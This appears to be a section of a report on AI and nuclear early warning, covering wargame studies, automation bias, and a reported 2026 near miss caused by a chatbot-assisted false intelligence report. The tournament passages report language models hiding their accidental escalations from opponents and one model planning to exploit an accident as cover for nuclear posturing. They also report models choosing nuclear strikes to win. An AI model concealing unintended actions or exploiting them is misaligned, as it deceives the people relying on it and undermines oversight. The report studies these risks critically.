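Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play against each other instead of answering single questions. Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. A turn went like this:

1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent's announcements.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action.
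3. It announced what it intended to do, then chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and gave territory to the side that had escalated further.

A side could win outright by gaining enough territory. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the program announced to the models and enforced.

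| Model | Open-ended games won | Timed games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 usually stayed well below nuclear use and lost territory to bolder opponents when there was no deadline, but it became far more aggressive when there was one. In one game with a deadline, it was losing a contest for mineral deposits on the last turn. It ordered a limited nuclear strike, arguing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won.

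This reversal is based on few games. If deadlines had made no difference, and GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, it would still have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. The timed scenarios also had different stakes from the open-ended ones. In one, the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike, and in another, defeat would destroy the government. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, though he thinks the deadlines explain most of the change.

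A deadline can reasonably lower the decision threshold somewhat, because it removes the option of waiting. But a government that used a nuclear weapon to win mining rights would be weighing the consequences very badly. Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which enough pressure could still overcome. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data. Either way, a warning crew always works against the clock, so a model that looks restrained in an untimed test may not be restrained during an alert.

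Payne calls GPT-5.2's open-ended play "pathologically passive", which is fair if the aim is to win, but the play looks much better when judged by its restraint. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns, one side lost a little territory, and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Most governments would prefer that outcome to a victory won with nuclear strikes.

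### Accidents that looked deliberate

The tournament simulated accidents in a way that resembles the problem of interpreting an ambiguous alert. Once a model took an action at the level of a nuclear warning or above, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps more severe. The replacement represented a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. The program informed the affected model of what had happened, but the opponent saw only the action.

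Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the affected models to consider telling the other side, but none ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the accidents instead. Claude, for example, noted that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Opponents treated the accidents as intentional aggression. Payne identifies this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances.

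The evidence for that error is weaker than it seems. In both examples Payne quotes, an opponent is judging Claude after an accident. At the higher levels of the ladder, Claude's actions went beyond its announcements 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and accidents could account for at most about 15 percentage points of that. So when Claude did more than it had announced at those levels, the odds were at least three to one that it had chosen to. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announcements in only about 10 per cent of all its actions, so an accident was a much more plausible explanation when it did. A good analyst would have been quicker to suspect an accident with GPT-5.2 than with Claude, just as a warning crew should be quicker to doubt a sensor with a record of faults.

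The models' failure to disclose their own accidents is more worrying. If one side doesn't disclose that an attack was unintended, the other has no way to learn this and will respond as if it were deliberate. A human leader might also keep quiet, out of embarrassment or to look strong. Payne did not test people, so the study doesn't show whether they would disclose accidents more often than the models did.

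Some models made the opposite mistake and dismissed real danger. In the game about a government's survival, Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings were a bluff because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Experience could similarly mislead an officer who has seen only false alarms. Payne counts a second game as a similar failure, but in that game Gemini had predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 did choose one, a final warning that became an attack only because of an accident.

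The scenario about an enemy first strike gave the models a reason to doubt the warning. Intelligence agencies were highly confident that the enemy was about to launch, but the country's briefing described its intelligence as only moderately reliable, with significant gaps. Claude noticed the gaps and argued that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by pulling its forces back to where they had been before the crisis. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. Claude's response does show instrument doubt, but the designers had written the grounds for that doubt into the briefing, whereas Petrov had to find his own.

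### When a model knows it is playing

A model may choose a nuclear strike to win a game but advise against one if a government asked. Some evidence suggests that the framing matters. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine engaged when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some of these models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

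The tournament's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and no model used any of the eight options for making concessions. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, adds that the accidents could only make an action more severe and that each model's totals include them. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, one because a model chose it and two because of accidents that affected GPT-5.2's actions.

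Public accounts of the results also disagree about what the models did. Payne writes that 95 per cent of games saw tactical nuclear use. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same figure for threats of nuclear strikes. The two are easy to confuse because Payne counts every level of his scale from a limited nuclear strike upwards as use, but two of the higher levels are only threats, for example to destroy major cities unless the enemy surrenders. A game could therefore count as having nuclear use even if nobody fired a nuclear weapon.

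GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers in the benchmark, but in every timed game of the tournament it reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use. Part of the difference arises because each game involved many decisions. An average game had about 31, so a 2 per cent chance of a strike at each one would produce at least one strike in nearly half of all games. The rest could come from the incentive to win, the chance to react to an opponent or the scale, which counts threats as use. The benchmark is the better guide to what a model would advise when asked once, while the tournament better shows how it might behave in a long contest that it is trying to win. An officer handling an alert needs something closer to the single piece of advice tested in the benchmark, but with a deadline.

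### How people do in the same games

Human players escalate too, so a high rate of escalation by models means little without a human comparison group. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had one, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academic research, who played in 48 teams advising an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models received the same material and had to simulate what such a team would do.

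The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The newer models therefore matched human choices less closely, but their choices were not necessarily worse, because the designers had made sure that no action was best. The models' aggression also followed no simple pattern. In the first half of the game, all three were more inclined than people to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

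The models represented disagreement poorly. The simulated teams discussed the crisis in what the researchers call "farcical harmony", and their choices hardly changed when the prompt described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A conference call of warning officers is useful partly because someone may object, and that benefit would be lost if one model played every part this way.

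The researchers told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not, but this made no detectable difference to the teams' decisions. It made no detectable difference to the decisions of the three models either. People with experience in national security do not automatically doubt an instrument, even when they have been told that it is unreliable.

In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao gave people a task much closer to a warning officer's. The 113 participants, about two thirds of whom had no relevant expertise, read 25 warning indicators about North Korea. They had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four scenarios, they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but 8.8 per cent of participants without machine advice struck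 first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never did so in ten attempts each, though that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 per cent. Over all five scenarios, GPT-3.5 struck first significantly more often than people did.

Tao's design asks for an estimate and a decision separately, so it measures restraint as well as accuracy. People and GPT-4 tended to launch once they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61 per cent, while GPT-3.5 did so at about 54 per cent. These thresholds are very low for starting a nuclear war. However, the survey volunteers had nothing to lose. They also knew the crisis was not real, an objection that applies to the models too.

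Developers have since replaced all the models that were compared with people, and the tournament's models are no longer the strongest available. The benchmark covers somewhat newer versions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but there seem to be no comparable public results for the best models of late 2026. The existing tests can't establish a trend. Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the level of nuclear use in Payne's games and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it in the benchmark, but the test changed along with the model. The lasting findings are that models differ a lot from one another and that small changes to a question can change the answer. Anyone planning to use a new model would have to test that version in the form officers would use.

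### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives expert warning officers and current models the same ambiguous alerts and then checks who was right. Jensen and colleagues call for expert answers to their own scenarios, which would help to show what is normal. To find out who is more accurate, researchers would also need cases with known answers. The experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers assemble several hundred alerts from test launches, old false alarms and real missile attacks in recent wars. They disguise the famous ones, because both officers and models will have read about Petrov.
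2. Officers and models receive the same sensor data, equipment fault logs and intelligence reports. New information arrives on a realistic timetable, and each has three minutes to give a first rating.
3. For every alert, they estimate the probability of an attack, recommend an action and name what they would check next. They may also ask to wait.
4. Some alerts return later with one thing changed, such as the political situation, the wording or the state of a sensor. Others return unchanged, to measure consistency.
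5. Researchers score false alarms, misses and the accuracy of the probabilities separately, and work out the threshold at which each participant acts.

The officers and the models would each need to judge about 430 real attacks for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between missing 5 per cent of attacks and missing 10 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Forty-three officers could do that with ten attacks each, though the test would need somewhat more officers if individual habits made each officer's answers similar to one another. The models could judge the same cases in an afternoon, and researchers could repeat the test whenever a developer released a new version.

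Researchers would still have to simulate nuclear attacks, so they should keep scores on simulated attacks separate from scores on real missiles. But some questions about a nuclear alert have a right answer whatever an attack looks like, such as when an empty radar screen becomes informative and whether two sensors that agree are independent. An officer or a model that fails such questions is reasoning badly, and researchers can test for this without data from a real attack.

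The experiment would measure restraint least well, because an officer in a test knows that nobody will die, and a model may treat the alert as another game. Researchers could make the test more realistic by slipping test alerts into ordinary shifts, as airport security managers do with fake weapons, but they could hardly let a crew believe in a nuclear attack for long. The recordings are also likely to be secret, so a government would have to run the experiment itself or share its data with someone who could.

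## People checking machine advice: experiments and a 2026 near miss

Most nuclear-armed states say they will keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so a machine is more likely to advise the warning officer than to replace the officer. The officer can correct the machine's mistakes only by forming a judgement that sometimes differs from its advice. In experiments since the 1990s, people with automated help often stopped forming such judgements.

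### Accepting bad advice and missing what the machine misses

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what contradicts it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

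*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to events shown on their gauges. Some also had an automated aid, which they knew could fail, whereas the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

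A warning crew could likewise rate a false alert as credible because the computer did, or ignore a faint plume because the computer raised no alert. The US Space Force's filter makes omissions harder to avoid because it removes tracks before operators see them, so if it discards a real launch, nothing on the screen will show it.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example, saying that its combat system correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected this. But the system could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew's mistake was ignoring correct data, not rejecting a machine's identification.

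### Fewer errors, less checking

People check a machine less when it has been dependable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes an early experiment in which people in a flight simulation had to steer, manage fuel and watch over an automated engine monitor. They caught 82 per cent of the monitor's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it stayed constant. The difference disappeared when watching the monitor was their only task. A warning crew in an alert also has to make calls and complete a checklist, so its situation is closer to the version with several tasks.

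These figures can illustrate what happens when engineers improve a warning system. Suppose the system makes 100 errors a year and the crew catches 82, so 18 get through. The improved system makes only 10 errors, and fewer get through, about 7, even though the crew now catches only a third of them. If the engineers had only halved the number of errors, about 34 would have got through, nearly twice as many as before. With these catch rates, the upgrade reduces the number of errors that get through only if the improved system makes fewer than about 27 a year.

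Petrov knew that the satellites were new and troublesome, so he might have doubted his alert less if the system had been more reliable. Much of that extra trust would have been reasonable, because an alert is stronger evidence when false alarms are rare. Trust becomes bias when it goes beyond what the system's record supports, for example when it extends to kinds of glare that have never occurred.

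The cause is not certain. The experiment compared steady with fluctuating reliability, so people may relax when a machine is predictable, whether or not it is accurate. If so, engineers could improve a system without making the crew check it less carefully, provided the crew regularly saw it fail.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Few of these experiments involved military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

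Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing and training they said the adviser had been through. They compared the first and second answers to see how much the advice had influenced people.

They expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with what a person knew about it, and registered that prediction before collecting the data. The results fitted:

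- People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice.
- People with a little knowledge relied on it too much.
- Among people who knew the most, the excess reliance levelled off.

Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

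The sample is large and varied, but the researchers measured participants' knowledge of AI rather than assigning it. People who have learned a little about AI may have trusted it more beforehand, so the curve doesn't establish that a short course would make an officer more biased. Participants also had nothing at stake.

The experiment used members of the public. Kahn and colleagues later ran it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. This gives reason to doubt the original argument for using the public, which was that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do the task differently.

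That is encouraging, but military education may not be the cause. The cadets took part in May 2025, at least about two years after the public did, and by then chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The comparison group also came from nine countries, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the training was responsible.

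### When two judges do worse than one

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and came mostly from tasks that involved making decisions rather than creating something.

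The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In a study of fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In a study of bird photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task can probably tell when the advice is wrong, while people who are worse at it than the machine will reject good advice as well as bad.

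Suppose the machine is right in a share $a$ of cases. The person overturns a share $f$ of its correct verdicts and corrects a share $c$ of its wrong ones. Together they are right in

$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c$$

of cases, which beats the machine alone only if $(1-a)c$ is larger than $af$. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time and the officer catches half of its errors, the officer improves the result only by overturning fewer than about 1 in 200 of its correct verdicts. The better the machine becomes, the more selective the officer has to be.

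Overall accuracy counts every error as equally bad, as most of the pooled experiments did. In a nuclear alert, an officer might lower overall accuracy and still do good by stopping one false alarm that would have led to a launch. The officer could also do great harm while raising accuracy, by rejecting the one true alert.

The meta-analysis suggests how to divide the work between officer and machine. A machine trained on thousands of launches may soon be better than an officer at reading a plume, if it isn't already. Asking the officer to check that reading would resemble the study of hotel reviews. The officer is more likely to help by judging things the machine has no data on, such as whether the current political situation makes an attack plausible.

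Nearly all the pooled experiments gave people more time than an alert would. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in an image were cancerous. AI advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. With only 28 participants the finding is tentative, and time pressure in a laboratory is mild compared with that of a nuclear alert.

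### Skills that fade

An officer who is still willing to disagree with a machine may lose the ability to judge when it is wrong. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

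A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study did not assign patients or doctors at random, and something else may have changed. In the later period, examinations done *with* the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier figure. That difference is small enough to be chance. It could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case the doctors lost less skill than the six-point fall suggests.

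The finding applies only partly to warning officers. A doctor searches a moving picture for something that may not be there, while a warning officer mostly assesses something the computer has already flagged. But both build their skill through practice. Warning crews get theirs largely from harmless events, and the Space Force's filter removed 80 per cent of false tracks in its trial. An officer who sees a fifth as many reflections and stray signals has less chance to learn what they look like, and the ones that get past the filter will not be typical.

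Pilots may be a closer comparison. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various kinds of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed. If warning officers are similar, automation would weaken their ability to question instruments sooner than their ability to recognise cues, and checking a machine depends most on the ability to question it.

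### The Chinese ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a failure outside the laboratory. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. The claim was false, and an analyst had produced it with the help of an AI chatbot.

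The account is based on four anonymous sources. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) summarises it in detail, and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a long extract showing how many sources supported each part.

| Question | What CNN reported | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| How did the analyst use AI? | To interpret intelligence related to the ship's manifest; the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts | Which chatbot it was, what the analyst asked, and whether it misread a document or made something up |
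| How did the error spread? | The analyst used AI again to write it up as a standard intelligence report | Whether anybody checked the claim before it circulated |
| How far did the operation get? | Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air, according to two sources in each case | How close the aircraft or boarding party came to the ship |
| Who found the mistake? | Officials who looked more closely at the report just before the operation | Their names and jobs, and what made them look |
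| What was on board? | Not what the report claimed | The real cargo and the destination |

Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that nobody knows exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. CNN's outline doesn't explain either. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", but this is an opinion about what a boarding would have led to.

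The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately reply either. At the start of October, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described the incident as not independently verified. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate it, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

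Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, if the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it. But the people who prepared the boarding don't seem to have trusted a machine. According to CNN, officials learned that AI had helped produce the report only when they investigated it. Until then it looked like an ordinary report from a human analyst, and Schuler notes that its familiar format seems to have lent it authority. Officers who had learned to be wary of AI would have had no reason to apply that wariness here.

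Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs crisis simulations at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out how uncertain their sources were. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

People did catch the error, which counts in favour of human checking, but they had longer than the three minutes a warning crew gets and could go back to the underlying intelligence. A similar report could also reach a warning officer as context. An officer who believed that a crisis with China was about to turn violent would assume a higher base rate of attack and take an ambiguous launch more seriously, even if the satellites and the software that reads them had no fault. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes the related argument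 that the consensus that people should control nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from the false confidence AI may create in the information leaders rely on, including information from outside the nuclear system.

### When accurate information is not enough

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in security and technology, argue that even a true report can lead people astray. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) write that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war with people nominally in charge, by amplifying existing weaknesses in their judgement.

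One weakness is psychic numbing, meaning that feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. Another is that people focus on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and neglect remote consequences such as famine. Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. It described a winnable ground war with Iran and offered a nuclear strike on a city as a quicker way to end it. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

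Later, participants saw both strikes side by side, one that would kill 100,000 people and one that would kill 2 million. Support for the deadlier strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, as the smaller death toll looked moderate by comparison.

The experiment is good evidence that the list of options affects the choice. A machine that drafts a commander's options can shift the decision without stating anything false. The evidence that AI makes numbing worse is weaker, because no AI took part. Slovic and Lin argue that it will, since warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. They imagine an AI that correctly detects missile launchers on the move and a worried official who reads the movement as possible preparations. This is plausible, but a machine that sorted the incoming information and put the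 casualties in context could also help.

Their argument complicates the case for keeping an officer in the chain as a source of restraint. That case assumes a person will feel how grave a catastrophe would be, but more than a quarter of people in this survey accepted 2 million deaths. The participants were not officers, and they were choosing how to end a war, not whether to believe an alert. Still, people do not automatically show restraint. Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

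### Training, showing uncertainty and judging first

The West Point results suggest that teaching officers about automation bias may help, but experiencing a system's failures probably works better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated control system with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail a few times in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. Staged faults could give warning crews the same experience, but the faults would have to vary, or the crews would learn to recognise the drill.

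Another proposal is to show how uncertain the machine's answer is, so that people check a score of 55 per cent more carefully than one of 99 per cent. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit, on average, from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer. A confidence score also can't help when it is high and the answer is wrong, as happened when Canale's malware classifier met an unfamiliar family of harmless programs. People also have to pass the uncertainty up the chain of command. Preparations to board the Chinese ship continued despite whatever doubts should have accompanied the chatbot's answer.

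Showing where a claim came from may be more useful than giving a percentage. Keating says a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was probably due to outdated data. After the strike, the software company Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to review the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. An alert could list which sensors contributed, when each last reported and whether a language model wrote any part of the summary. That would have given the officers planning the boarding a reason to look earlier.

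The most promising remedy is for the person to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. As a group, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least. But the participants in the nine-country experiment and the pathologists had also answered first, and both groups still gave up correct answers for wrong ones.

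Judging first has another advantage if somebody records the officer's first answer. Even if the officer then gives in to the machine, others on the conference call can see that the two disagreed. The first answer is also independent evidence, because the machine's verdict has not influenced it.

Missile warning officers have difficulty judging the data independently because the alert that summons them also reveals the computer's conclusion. Nobody could watch every raw track in case one mattered, but a second crew could make an independent judgment after an alert. The system would send them the sensor data without the computer's classification, mixed with recorded tracks from past launches and false alarms, and they would rate each track before learning which was live. They would need access to the original measurements and would have to work within the same three minutes.

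## What is lost and gained when no person can refuse an alert

Suppose engineers build a machine that judges alerts with the same rates of false alarms and misses as a trained crew. A government could then send the machine's rating straight to the President, with nobody in between able to change it to "no". The typical rating would be no less accurate, but opponents say the change would remove a second opinion, a pause for more evidence, somebody to hold responsible and a conscience.

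### A second judge who makes different mistakes

Suppose the software and the crew each wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false alarms, and an alert goes to the President only if both confirm it. If their errors are independent, 1 per cent of false alarms will reach the President. If a second copy of the software replaces the crew, both copies will make the same mistakes and the share will rise to 10 per cent, even though each check is as accurate as before.

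Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. If each wrongly confirms a share $p$ of false alarms, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both wrongly confirm is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The table applies this to judges who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. The correlations come from the forecasting and reasoning tests described earlier, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it for missile warning.

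| Two judges | Correlation of errors | False alarms that both confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| Two human forecasters | about 0.2 | 2.8% |
| Language models from different families, on reasoning problems | 0.47 | 5.2% |
| Language models from different companies, on forecasts | 0.77 | 7.9% |
| Two copies of one model | 1 | 10% |

There seems to be no public measurement for an officer paired with a machine. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, expect the two to make different errors, because a learned system picks up what is statistically likely while people reason about causes. They illustrate this with a riddle in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is the surgeon's son. The riddle puzzles many people because they assume the surgeon is a man, when she is the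 boy's mother. When given a version that said the surgeon was the boy's father, a language model still answered "mother", because the original riddle appeared so often in its training data.

The example shows that a person and a model can fail on different versions of one problem, but a single example does not measure how correlated their failures are.

Using several different programs could restore much of the lost independence, provided they use different evidence. Sunlight on clouds can cause a false alert in a program that reads satellite data, but it produces no radar echo, so a program that reads only radar data would not make the same mistake. Those two programs might be more independent than two officers looking at one screen. People add knowledge that nobody thought to put into a dataset, such as the fact that engineers are testing the warning computer that morning.

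Requiring a second, independent judge to confirm an alert also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each judge misses 5 per cent of real attacks, two independent judges will together miss almost 10 per cent, while two copies of the same judge will still miss only 5 per cent. A government that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm might therefore not want anyone to have a veto.

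Sabotage is another reason to avoid identical judges. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, notes that a hacker or coup plotter who gains control of one commander does not automatically control the subordinates, because they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse. Perfectly loyal machines in their place would carry out a corrupted order without resistance. In a warning network, someone who tampered with shared software could make every command post report the same attack. The crews of June 1980 noticed that their posts disagreed, but in this case there would be no disagreement to notice. Torges suggests limiting how much any one part of a network controls and avoiding vulnerabilities that all parts share, which designers can do with machines as well as with people.

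### A pause for more evidence

An officer who hesitates gives the radars time to detect the missiles or find nothing, which was enough to settle the decision in the earlier worked example.

A designer can build the same pause into software, which would hold every alert until the radars should have detected something, however frightened the people around it were. Human hesitation is much less dependable. Strategic Air Command hardly paused in June 1980, while the officer on the Stark delayed only a harmless radio warning.

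But the designer of a programmed pause has to decide in advance what is worth waiting for. An officer can wait for something nobody anticipated, such as a call back from a technician. The American rules for theatre warning also already let a site commander drop a safeguard in a crisis, and somebody could shorten a programmed pause just as easily.

How long anyone can wait depends mostly on national policy. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) find that states appear to be holding more firmly to policies of launching before enemy warheads land. They quote a retired colonel of China's rocket force who said that China could retaliate within minutes, before an enemy's weapons arrived. A government with such a policy can't give an officer or a program much time.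 In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball proposes moving away from prompt retaliation, which would give them more time than any change at the warning consoles.

Removing the crew could also save time. In Blair's timetable, the crews take about three minutes to rate an alert and the President has about seven to decide. A machine that rated the alert in seconds could give the President about ten minutes. This is probably the best argument for automating the rating, if the government uses the extra minutes to check the evidence.

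The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that AI could shorten the time for decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. That is more likely in a conventional battle, where each side can speed up in response to the other. Faster software can't make an intercontinental missile arrive sooner, but newer weapons can reduce warning time because some fly faster and others are harder to detect.

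### Who would be responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. When a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its makers and operators may be unable to do either.

Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes make bad choices, the commander who sent it did not choose its target, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

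If a machine only rates alerts, the President still gives the order and is the obvious person to blame if it is a mistake. But suppose the machine rates sunlight as an attack with high confidence, and the President has a few minutes and no way to check. Blaming the President alone would seem unfair, yet nobody else decided that the alert was real.

One reply is that officials chose to rely on the machine. If they installed a system knowing that it would confirm some false alarms, they are responsible for taking that risk, much as the owners of a chemical plant are responsible for an explosion even if they could not have predicted exactly how it would happen. Investigators can often trace such decisions. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado, for example, traced the criteria that people had written into the Patriot software.

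Having a human officer doesn't always make it clear who is responsible either. Admiral Crowe thought the captain of the Vincennes had no other prudent choice, which left nobody clearly to blame for about 290 deaths. Petrov believed his investigators wanted a scapegoat. An officer who has to approve whatever the machine reports would be convenient to blame but would have prevented nothing. Stadelmann and colleagues draw on research on "meaningful human control", which holds that a person's presence or formal veto is not enough, and that the whole system has to respond to human reasons and let others trace who was responsible.

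After a nuclear war there might be no court to hold anyone to account, so accountability matters mainly because it makes people more careful beforehand. That is a good reason to name the officials who answer for the software, its thresholds and each update, but a weaker reason to keep an officer at the console, because fear of blame can push an officer to send a false report or to withhold a valid one. Under the American definitions for theatre warning, for example, withholding a valid report is already considered worse than sending a false one.

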